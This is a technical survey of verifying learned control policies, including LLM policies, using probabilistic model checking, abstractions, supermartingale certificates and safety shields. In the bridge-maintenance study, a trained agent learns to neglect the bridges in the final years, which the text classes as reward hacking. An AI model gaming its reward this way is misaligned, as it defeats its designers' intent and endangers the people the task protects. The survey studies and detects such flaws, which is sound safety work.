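In the bridge study, an exact check found that the trained agent uses up its whole maintenance budget with a probability of 0.00000117. A simulation would need about 850,000 runs, on average, to produce one such case, but COOL-MC built the chain and computed the probability in under a minute. Every run in this model ends after 20 years, so about 20 rounds of value iteration cover all possible runs and can reliably compute even a probability this small.

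An exact check can also compare a policy with the best one possible. Under the trained agent, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55%, while another policy avoids failure altogether. To find out where the agent goes wrong, Gross changed the date that the network receives so that it always appeared to be one of the last four years, and the probability of failure rose to 7.5%. The agent had been rewarded for keeping the bridges standing cheaply, and nothing after year 20 counted, so it had evidently learned to neglect them towards the end. The average reward during training would not have revealed this neglect, which Gross classes as reward hacking, meaning that an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

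The gap is wider for platelets, where the trained agent runs out within 100 days with probability 2.9%, while the lowest probability any policy can achieve is about 3 in 10 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agent's training also penalised it for letting platelets expire. In about half the stockouts, the stock had never fallen below five units beforehand, so staff watching the level would have had no warning.

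These figures are reliable only if the model and its labels are accurate. Gross made up many of the probabilities of deterioration in the bridge model, so 3.55% is not an estimate for any real bridge. The model in the platelet study adds the next morning's delivery before it records the new stock level, and "stockout" means a recorded level of zero. If demand exceeds the stock on a day when an order is on its way, patients go without platelets but the model records no stockout. The risk of a shortage could be well above 2.9%. Storm computed the probability of a stockout as the model defines it, so a more precise calculation would not have revealed these missed shortages.

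### A treatment policy for sepsis

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, is a harder test of what such results mean, because the model comes from real patients. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, February 2026) analyses a public benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Those researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 716 states, each described by 47 averages, such as age, blood pressure and blood chemistry. An extra initial state leads to each of these states with the probability that a patient arrived in that condition. Every four hours, the agent picks one of 25 actions, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A run ends in survival or death, based on whether the patient was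 alive after 90 days.

Writing all 47 measurements into the PRISM model produced files of several gigabytes, and the model checker ran out of memory. Gross therefore numbered the states and had COOL-MC look up the measurements whenever it queried the policy or attached a label to a state. Requirements can refer to these labels. For example, "severe organ dysfunction" marks states in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, and "low blood pressure" marks states in the bottom quarter for blood pressure.

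The MDP is small enough to solve in full, so Gross first computed what any treatment policy at all could achieve in it.

| Outcome in the model | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.875 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 0.299 | 0.467 |
| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 0.205 | 0.415 |
| Severe organ dysfunction at some point | 0.443 | not reported |
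| Low blood pressure at some point | 0.527 | not reported |
| Death without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 0.050 | not reported |

Treatment can therefore change the probability of survival by 24 percentage points, but no policy can keep the probability of low blood pressure below 52.7%. Each bound comes from its own best or worst policy, so the policy that does most to prevent low blood pressure may not be the one that saves the most patients.

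Gross then trained a neural network in two stages. The network first learned to copy the optimal policy that Storm had computed. It then went through reinforcement learning with a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Unlike Storm's policy, which is a list of actions for numbered states, the network takes measurements as input and could in principle be applied to patients outside the model. In the chain it induces, patients survive with probability 0.8751, which equals the optimum. Because both training stages relied on known optimal actions, this result is little evidence of whether reinforcement learning would find such a policy unaided. Inducing the chain reduces the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045 but keeps all 717 states.

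Further queries show how the policy treats patients. About 21.6% survive without ever receiving fluid or vasopressors. At some point, the policy gives 54.1% of patients the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors, and 10.3% the maximum dose of both.

To find out which measurements matter, Gross cut the network's connections to one input at a time, rebuilt the chain and recomputed survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival by far the most. A second test shuffled the values of one input across states and counted how often the chosen action changed. By this measure, the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The network receives only 716 fixed sets of measurements, however, so it may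 instead use the previous dose mainly to tell them apart. Either strategy works in the model but could fail with a patient whose past doses and present condition are not related in the usual way.

Gross established that this policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751 in the model and that no policy can do better. Both results follow by calculation from the model's 717 states and their transition probabilities.

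We can conclude much less about patients. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment may have changed since. Each state groups together patients who differ in ways that could matter. The transition probabilities are estimates of what happened after doctors chose certain doses, and doctors may have had reasons for their choices that the 47 measurements don't capture. This could make a dose look better or worse than it is. Analyzing the MDP cannot reveal these problems, because the analysis takes the probabilities as given. Gross repeats the benchmark creators' warning that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice. The finding about past doses is probably the most useful outside the model, because it concerns the network and gives a specific reason to distrust it.

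### Language models as policies

COOL-MC only needs the policy to give an action for each state, so the policy doesn't have to be a small network trained for the task. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, October 2025) uses a language model instead. The paper's tool, developed at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, takes five inputs: an MDP, a language model, a PCTL requirement, an encoder that turns each state into a prompt, and a parser that turns the reply into an action. For Frozen Lake, the prompt contains a description of the grid, the holes and the slippery ice, the agent's position, and an instruction to name one action. If the reply contains no valid action, the parser can use a default.

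The researchers tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the third task, a trader tries to increase a sum of money without losing everything.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
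| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Some policies have a zero probability of failure because they do very little. Mistral never falls into the water, but its chain has only four states and the shortest path to the goal passes through seven, so it never reaches the goal. Similarly, a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt. The language models' taxi results are not quite comparable with the trained policy's, because the prompt asked the models only to get to the petrol station and didn't mention passengers. Their chains have between 6 and 11 states, compared with 252 for the trained policy.

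Speed is a bigger obstacle for language models than for small networks. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The other four models finished within 15 seconds. At DeepSeek-R1's rate, the 5,209 states of the platelet chain would take almost eight weeks.

Every result also depends on the exact prompt, parser and random seed. The researchers fixed the seed so that the same prompt always produces the same reply. The software that ran the models didn't provide next-word probabilities, so the researchers couldn't include every possible reply, the way Gross and Spieker had included every possible action for stochastic policies. The check therefore covers only one possible reply to each prompt. The risk could be very different across the full range of actions, as in Crazy Climber.

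The restriction to memoryless policies excludes even more. The tool sends each state in a fresh prompt, so the reply can't depend on earlier moves. Most language-model agents, however, work from a growing record of instructions, their own notes and the results of the tools they have used. One could make that record part of the state, but ten possible observations per step would give $10^{20}$ different states after 20 steps. Agents with memory and tools generally need a different approach, such as monitoring them as they run.

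A language model can also write a policy instead of acting as one. In his November 2026 study of weight-space programming, Gross gave two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a requirement and the PRISM code of a task, and asked them to write every weight of a small network as a number. COOL-MC then checked the network. On Frozen Lake, the taxi task and the stock market, all 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success before the language models had received any feedback from the model checker. This approach also avoids the slow step, since runs averaged between one and eight calls to the language model, depending on the task, and the finished network runs quickly and never changes.

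Gross also set a stricter requirement for the taxi: it must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the network's weights to correct the actions in the other states. The share of optimal actions rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After Gross's program returned this result to the language model, one more edit repaired the network. The share of optimal actions is a poor guide to safety because it counts a state the taxi never visits the same as one it passes through on every trip.

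Changing the task had a similar effect. Six of the taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks in a model with three jobs, four completed all three with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original results were correct for all six, but the two-job model ends at the second delivery, so it doesn't cover what the taxi would do next.

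## Bounding the risk of neural controllers in continuous environments

COOL-MC adds states to its chain one by one until no new ones appear. When a state includes a position and a speed, both real numbers, a run could start in infinitely many states, so this procedure can't cover them all. It can handle a single starting state if each step has only a few possible outcomes, because the runs of up to ten steps from that state then form a finite Markov chain. But a controller has to be safe throughout a range of starting states, and solving such chains for a million of them proves nothing about the states in between.

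Researchers therefore usually settle for proving an upper bound on the risk that holds from every starting point in the range. A small example can illustrate the two main ways to prove such a bound. A robot works near a ledge, and its distance from the edge, $d$ metres, can be any positive number. At each step its controller moves it one metre away from the edge, but with probability 0.2 the robot slips and ends up one metre closer instead. It comes to harm if $d \le 0$. It starts between 2 and 3 metres from the edge.

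### Grouping states into regions

An abstraction replaces the infinitely many states with a finite number of regions. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to neural controllers with an algorithm called MOSAIC. It needs a trained network that picks one action in each state, a known model of the physics, and the probability of each fault that can occur when the controller acts. It works as follows:

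1. Divide the starting states into boxes. A box gives a range for each variable, such as an angle between 0 and 0.1 and a speed between 0 and 0.2.
2. Find out which action the network picks in each box. MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive elsewhere, then computes limits on that output over the whole box. If both limits are negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If both are positive, it picks the action nowhere in the box. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and tries again.
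3. Compute a new box that contains every state the system could reach from the old one in a single step. Do this for each possible fault, and record its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the time limit. Stop early at any box that overlaps the failure states, and count the whole box as a failure.
5. Pass the boxes to PRISM as an MDP and compute the highest probability of failure.
6. Split the starting boxes whose bound is too high, and recompute them.

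The choices in this MDP represent uncertainty about where the system is within a box, not decisions by the controller. A box may contain one part where the network pushes left and another where it pushes right. The abstraction doesn't record which part the system is in, so the MDP includes a choice between them. Bacci and Parker prove that the maximum probability of failure over these choices is never below the true probability from any point in the box.

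In this example, the ledge robot has a time limit of three steps and a single starting box from 2 to 3 metres. One slip moves the box to between 1 and 2 metres, and a second moves it to between 0 and 1. That box touches the edge, so it counts as a failure, and the bound is $0.2^2$, or 4%. A robot that starts at 2.5 metres needs three slips to fall, so its true risk is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Splitting the starting box at 2.5 metres lowers the bound for the upper half to 0.8%. The lower half keeps its bound of 4%, which is the true risk only for a robot that starts at exactly 2 metres. Further splitting would shrink the part with the 4% bound but never remove it.

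Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems, with each action running twice by mistake with probability 0.2. The first was balancing a pendulum, described by its angle and speed. Its MDP had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The bound was zero in part of the starting region. The second was cartpole, balancing a pole on a moving cart, which is described by four variables. Its MDP had up to 75,000 states, and the analysis took about 30 minutes.

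Both analyses covered only seven steps. In the standard version of cartpole a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so seven steps last 0.14 seconds. Longer runs are difficult to analyze partly because each new box usually includes some states the system can't reach. The next step starts from those states too, so the error builds up.

### Controllers that act at random

MOSAIC's network always picks the same action in the same state. A stochastic policy is harder to abstract because its action probabilities can vary within a box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an interval MDP, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the network's probability of braking ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 across a box, the transition for braking gets the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. A version of value iteration then finds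 the highest risk possible for any probabilities within the intervals.

Bacci and Parker find the intervals with mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit in their networks either outputs zero or passes on its input, so a zero-or-one variable can record which it does. The solver finds the highest and lowest score that the network can give each action within the region. Converting scores to probabilities preserves their order, so limits on the scores yield limits on the probabilities. If an interval is too wide, the algorithm samples 1,000 states in the region, looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones, and splits the region there.

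The regions can be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes. To save time, the program can merge a new region into an older one that contains it. Bacci and Parker tried these options on a paddle that has to keep a ball bouncing, a car that has to avoid hitting the one in front, and a pendulum. The time limits below are generally the longest that their program could handle within three hours.

| Task | Steps | Regions | Bound on risk | Time |
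|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles, merged | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles, not merged | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons, merged | 0 | 33 min |
| Car | 7 | rectangles, merged, wide intervals | 62% | 29 min |
| Car | 7 | octagons, not merged, narrower intervals | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles, not merged | 5.7% | 69 min |

More flexible shapes didn't always help. For the car, general shapes gave higher bounds than octagons, possibly because they grouped large areas that eventually overlapped with the unsafe states.

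Later work has improved abstractions, but the number of variables has stayed small. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) divides the two variables of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, into 1,008 tiles. Building the model for a neural policy took about 300 seconds on a laptop, but the model's transitions are estimated from samples, so the result holds only with a stated statistical confidence. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) also work from samples, but store the abstraction in factored form instead of as one flat list of transitions. This needed up to 23 times less memory than a leading method and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. Their largest example, a planar robot, has four variables, the same number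 as cartpole in 2020.

The network itself also limits these methods. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that splitting regions until the network's output is clear can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

### A function that bounds the risk

The other approach uses a certificate instead of following runs step by step. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes systems that produce each result together with a certificate that others can check. For a controller, the certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. *The Treachery of Certificates* (Neustroev, 2026) gives the example of a swinging double pendulum, where the certificate is the pendulum's energy. Friction constantly drains this energy, so we can tell, without calculating its motion, that the pendulum must eventually stop.

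In a random system, the number may rise on some steps as long as it doesn't rise on average. A supermartingale certificate for safety is a function $V$ that meets three conditions:

- $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state $x$.
- $V(x) \ge 1$ in every unsafe state.
- From every state that is not unsafe, the average value of $V$ after the next step is at most $V(x)$.

The name comes from gambling, where a supermartingale is a game in which a player's expected fortune never exceeds the present one.

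These conditions imply that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $V(x_0)$, the value at the start. To see why, freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe. The average of $V$ over all runs then never rises above $V(x_0)$. Let $p_t$ be the fraction of runs that have become unsafe by step $t$. Each of these contributes at least 1 to the average and every other run contributes at least 0, so

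$$p_t \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V(x_t)] \;\le\; V(x_0)$$

This is true for every $t$, so the bound has no time limit. It is a case of Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory.

For the ledge robot, try $V(d) = 0.25^d$. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 when $d \le 0$. After one step, its average value is

$$0.8 \times 0.25^{d+1} + 0.2 \times 0.25^{d-1} = (0.2 + 0.8) \times 0.25^d = 0.25^d$$

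The average doesn't rise, so $V$ is a certificate. A robot that starts at 2.5 metres falls with probability at most $0.25^{2.5}$, or 3.1%, however long it works. The true probability is $(1/4)^3$, or 1.6%, because the robot has to get three metres closer to fall, and its chance of ever getting one metre closer than it is now is 1/4. The bound is exact at 2 and 3 metres but too high in between.

Many controllers also have a goal to reach. The usual certificate for reaching the goal while avoiding harm requires $V$ to fall by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ on average at each step outside the goal. Because $V$ can't fall below zero, a run takes at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps on average. The robot then reaches its goal before any harm with probability at least $1 - V(x_0)$. As Neustroev points out, nothing limits $V$ after the run reaches the goal. The guarantee therefore ends there,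 and a drone certified to reach its landing pad could still tip over afterwards.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

Neustroev describes finding a certificate as the bottleneck, and checking one as easy. A little algebra was enough to find one for the ledge robot. For a neural controller, researchers usually train a second network to represent $V$. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use two programs in a loop. A learner trains the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then tries to prove that the conditions hold in every state, and sends back the states where the proof fails. The learner trains on those states and may also adjust the controller, so the guarantee applies to the final controller, which can differ from the original.

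The verifier divides the states into small cells and computes the average fall in $V$ at the centre of each. To cover the rest of the cell, it uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the fall at the centre is greater than the most it could change within the cell, the condition holds throughout. If not, the verifier divides the cell further, unless it has found a state that clearly breaks a condition.

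Suppose a verifier used this method to check $V(d) = 0.5^d$, another certificate for the ledge robot. At 2.5 metres, $V$ is 0.177 and its average after one step is 0.141, a fall of 0.035. Beyond 2 metres, a cautious estimate is that the size of this fall changes by at most 0.312 per metre. Within 0.1 metres of 2.5, it changes by at most 0.031, which is less than 0.035, so one calculation covers every distance from 2.4 to 2.6 metres. The original certificate, $0.25^d$, would fail this check on any grid because its average doesn't fall at all. The method needs the average to fall by some margin, which makes the bound less precise. From 2.5 metres, $0.5^d$ gives a bound of only 17.7%.

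Very low risk limits make $V$ extremely steep, so the cells have to be tiny. For a limit of one in a million, $V$ has to be a million times greater in unsafe states than at the start. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which only has to rise by about 14. In one of their examples, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants.

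With both improvements, they proved success probabilities of 99.9999% on four tasks with two variables, in about three minutes or less on average. With neither improvement, their program reached at most 99.9% on one of these tasks and 80% on two others, and failed on the fourth. They also proved 99.9999% on one task with three variables and 99.99% on another, both in under ten minutes. On a task with four variables, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten attempts.

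Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) combine learning and checking in *Training with Hard Constraints*. Their training penalty measures the worst possible violation in every cell, so when it reaches zero, the certificate is proved. They tested how well the method scales on a random process that keeps the same form as variables are added. Each certificate proves a success probability of at least 95%.

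| Variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The five-variable result is for this test process and doesn't involve a neural controller. The largest systems for which they trained a controller together with its certificate have three variables. One is a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, which must change from near-hovering to forward flight in disturbed air. Training took almost 23 hours and produced a proof that the manoeuvre succeeds with probability at least 95%.

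Kong and colleagues also offer a version without cells, which checks the conditions only at random states. It handled ten variables in 94 seconds using a million samples. With near certainty, the conditions then hold in all but 0.013% of the states. Many runs could still pass through that small share of states, so the bound on risk follows only if the conditions hold there too, which the method doesn't prove.

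### Comparing the two methods

| | Abstraction | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | 6 to 20 steps in Bacci and Parker's experiments | no limit, but usually ends at the goal |
| Largest number of variables | 4 | 5 with a full proof, 10 with sampling |
| How to get a lower bound on risk | use smaller regions | find a better function |
| Noise | known probabilities or intervals | usually a known distribution |

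The time limits are short because Bacci and Parker build their models one step at a time from the start. An abstraction that covers the whole state space in advance, such as Nazeri and Soudjani's, can handle requirements without a time limit. The limit on dimension is harder to avoid because most of these methods divide up the states, which brings back state-space explosion. Adaptive splitting greatly reduces the number of cells, but Kong and colleagues still needed 27 times as long for five variables as for four.

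An abstraction also gives the user a clear way to improve a bound, since splitting a region shows where the risk is concentrated. A certificate offers no comparable way to improve its bound. If training settles on $0.5^d$, the result does not indicate that the certificate $0.25^d$ exists and gives a bound less than a fifth as high.

Both methods can give a false guarantee if the noise is worse than assumed. Suppose the ledge robot slips with probability 0.25 instead of 0.2. The average of $0.25^d$ then rises by 19% at each step, so the function is no longer a certificate. The true risk from 2.5 metres is $(1/3)^3$, or 3.7%, which exceeds the certificate's bound of 3.1%. The looser certificate, $0.5^d$, remains valid for any slip probability up to 1/3 because the slack that weakens its bound also leaves room for errors in the model. An interval MDP can handle such errors by taking the worst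 slip probability in a range, and *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews ways to construct these models from data. Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the system's dynamics to future work.

### A high bound doesn't show that a controller is unsafe

The bouncing-ball results show why an upper bound on risk should not be read as an estimate. Merged rectangles gave a bound of 63%, but Bacci and Parker used octagons to prove that, for the same starting conditions and time limit, the ball never stops bouncing. Some of the rectangles had grown so large that they overlapped with the unsafe states, which no actual run reached. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) includes a more extreme case, in which the abstraction's lower and upper bounds are 0 and 1 and so give no information.

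Failure to find a certificate is also inconclusive. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, that rules out only one candidate for $V$, and another function might work for the same controller. Training may also have run out of time. Even a successful proof can understate how safe a controller is. Kong and colleagues set out to prove a success probability of at least 95% for each controller they trained, and every simulated run succeeded.

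Showing that a controller is unsafe requires different evidence, such as simulated failures or a proved lower bound on the risk. Bacci and Parker's method does not provide a lower bound, so with an upper bound of 3.1% for the car, the true risk could be 3% or zero.

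## What can be proved about shields that block risky actions

A shield is a separate component that replaces the agent's actions when it rates them too risky. The guarantee belongs to the shield, so it still holds after the agent is retrained, whereas a risk bound for a trained controller has to be proved again. The shield's designer needs a good model of the agent's surroundings but doesn't need to know how the agent works, so the same shield can protect an agent that is still learning or one that is too large to analyse.

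### Filtering before or after the agent chooses

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe two places to put a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The difference matters mainly for learning. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) notes that an agent trained without a shield may rely on an unsafe strategy, so adding a shield later can reduce its performance more.

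*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable in proofs. Listing every choice that a post-shield would leave unchanged gives a pre-shield, and replacing every choice not on a pre-shield's list gives a post-shield.

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function with two inputs, the history of the current run and the choice that the agent proposes. A choice assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.3 to "fast". The history records the states so far, the actions taken and the probabilities behind each one. The output is the choice that the agent carries out. The function has no other input, so its output can't depend on what the agent would have done if the run had gone differently.

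Ideally, a shield would have two properties:

- **Safety.** Whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy meets the safety threshold.
- **Permissiveness.** If a policy already meets the threshold, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Either one is easy to achieve alone. A shield that always imposes the safest action is safe, and one that never intervenes is permissive.

### Both properties are possible when no risk is allowed

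Alshiekh and colleagues designed the classical shield for requirements that an agent must never break. A state is safe if some policy starting there is certain to avoid harm. The classical shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is safe. For example, if a car is heading for a cliff, the shield has to slow it down while there is still room to brake, because a state where it is too late to brake is already unsafe.

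The classical shield is safe because a run that starts in a safe state can only move to other safe states, each of which has at least one allowed action. It is also permissive, because it blocks only actions that no safe policy would propose. A blocked action has a positive probability of leading to a state from which no policy is certain to avoid harm, so any policy that sometimes proposes one has an overall risk above zero.

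The second argument works only when the threshold is zero. In that case, one risky action in one reachable state is enough to disqualify a policy.

A threshold of zero is often too strict. Under it, the corridor robot could never go fast, and the software agent couldn't meet it, since even its safest policy does harm in 0.20% of runs.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. A model checker computes a risk $r(a)$ for each action $a$, which is the probability of harm if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The delta-shield allows the action if

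$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le r_{\min}$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the risk of the safest action in the same state. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action can be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because a fixed limit could block every action when all of them are dangerous. The delta-shield always leaves at least one action. It also needs little computation while the agent is running, because the risks are stored in a lookup table, and the designer can change $\delta$ during the run. The model only has to cover what matters for safety. For a self-driving taxi, that includes the other cars but not which passengers are still waiting. In their experiments, this made the models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

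Small risks add up. An example by Heck and colleagues has three stages, which we can picture as parts of a delivery route. In each of the first two stages, the agent can take a shortcut that causes harm with probability 0.1 or a harmless detour. The last stage has only one road, which also causes harm with probability 0.1. The safety threshold is 0.2.

| Route | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 0.1 |
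| One shortcut, at either stage | $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ |
| Two shortcuts | $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.271$ |

The agent can therefore take one shortcut without exceeding the threshold, but not two. At both stages, the delta-shield rates the shortcut at 0.19 and the detour at 0.1. With $\delta = 0.5$, it allows both shortcuts because $0.5 \times 0.19$ is less than 0.1, so the agent can take both and exceed the threshold. With $\delta = 0.6$, it blocks both, although either one alone would be acceptable. No value of $\delta$ gives the right result, because the rating at the second stage doesn't depend on what the agent did at the first.

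Another problem with the delta-shield is that when the safest action carries no risk ($r_{\min} = 0$), any positive $\delta$ blocks every action that carries some. An additive version allows an action if its risk exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed margin. For the corridor robot, where each attempt at going fast has a rated risk of 0.02, a margin below 0.02 rules out going fast, and a margin of 0.02 or more allows it every time.

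### Permissive controllers

Earlier work on permissive controllers did account for how risks add up. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) describes controllers that allow a set of actions in each state instead of a single one, so that they can still work if an action unexpectedly becomes unavailable. Such a controller is sound if every policy that chooses only allowed actions meets the requirement.

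In one example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. It takes an average of 3.5 moves if it starts by going south and 5 if it starts by going east. A sound controller can allow both directions at the start and a single direction in each later state, because the average is at most five either way.

Dräger and colleagues find the most permissive controller by attaching a penalty to each action that the controller rules out and minimising the total. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. Their program uses mixed-integer linear programming and finds increasingly permissive controllers as it runs, so a user can stop it early.

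For an agent that doesn't randomise, a permissive controller is the same as a pre-shield without memory. On the delivery route, a sound shield of this kind can allow the shortcut at the first stage or at the second, but not at both. Each version blocks some safe policies that the other allows. A shield with memory can avoid this problem by recording the first choice and allowing the second shortcut only to agents that took the first detour.

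### Why no shield can have both properties

Heck and colleagues prove that memory isn't enough in general. Their proof uses an MDP with five states: a start, two rooms, a safe end and harm. From the start, chance sends the agent to the left or right room with probability 0.5 each. In either room, the agent can take a harmless action, which leads to the safe end, or a harmful one, which is certain to cause harm. The threshold is 0.5. Consider three policies:

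| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | harmless | 0.5 |
| B | harmless | harmful | 0.5 |
| C | harmful | harmful | 1 |

Policies A and B both meet the threshold, so a permissive shield has to allow the harmful action in the left room under policy A and in the right room under policy B. If an agent following policy C enters the left room, the history and the proposed choice are the same as under policy A, so the shield allows the harmful action. It also allows the harmful action in the right room, where they are the same as under policy B. The shield therefore never changes policy C, which does harm with probability 1, so a permissive shield for this MDP can't be safe.

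The same argument works for a threshold of 1% if the agent enters each room with probability 1% and otherwise finishes safely. Heck and colleagues prove the result for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

More computing power or a better model wouldn't help, because the proof covers every shield that decides from the history and the proposed choice. The threshold limits the total over all paths, but a shield has information about only one of them. In the left room, whether the harmful action is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the history doesn't show.

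Policy A counts as safe, even though it is certain to do harm in one of the rooms, because the threshold limits the average over all runs.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

Since a shield has no information about the other paths, it has to rely on an assumption about them. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk on the observed path, called the incurred risk:

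$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\,Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the first $k$ steps of this path, and $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest possible risk from the state reached. $Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1})$ is the risk if the agent chooses $d_{k+1}$ there and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a choice if the total is at most $\lambda - V_{\min}(s_0)$, the threshold minus the lowest possible risk from the start. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

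The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It adds up how much risk the agent has avoided compared with the worst policy, called the incurred safety:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\,V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k, d_{k+1})\,\bigr]$$

The total has the same terms as before, but with the highest possible risks. The shield allows a choice only if this total is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \lambda$.

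On the delivery route, suppose that the agent tosses a fair coin between the shortcut and the detour at the first stage.

| Shield | Calculation for the coin toss | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.045$ | at most $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ | allowed |
| Pessimistic | $0.271 - (0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19) = 0.0405$ | at least $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$ | replaced by the detour |

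The optimistic shield can fail in this example. Suppose the agent always takes the second shortcut, whatever the coin toss. If the first choice was the shortcut, the agent reaches the second stage with probability 0.45, and the second shortcut adds $0.45 \times 0.09 = 0.0405$ to the incurred risk. If the first choice was the detour, the probability is 0.5 and the second shortcut adds 0.045. The totals are 0.0855 and 0.09, both within the budget of 0.1, so the shield allows the second shortcut in both cases. But each total leaves out the risk that the second shortcut adds on the other path. The true extra risk is $0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305$, which exceeds the budget and brings the probability of harm to 0.2305.

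The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the threshold, but it blocks some safe policies. If an agent takes the first detour, the shield allows any choice afterwards, because even the worst continuation has a risk of only 0.19. Taking the first shortcut and then the second detour has the same risk, but the shield blocks the first shortcut because the agent might go on to take the second one too.

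Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is permissive and the pessimistic shield is safe. The optimistic shield also has a weaker form of safety, since it intervenes once no safe policy could have made the choices observed so far. The pessimistic shield has a weaker form of permissiveness, since it intervenes only if some unsafe policy could have made those choices. With a threshold of zero, both reduce to the classical shield.

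### Building a safe shield from observed behaviour

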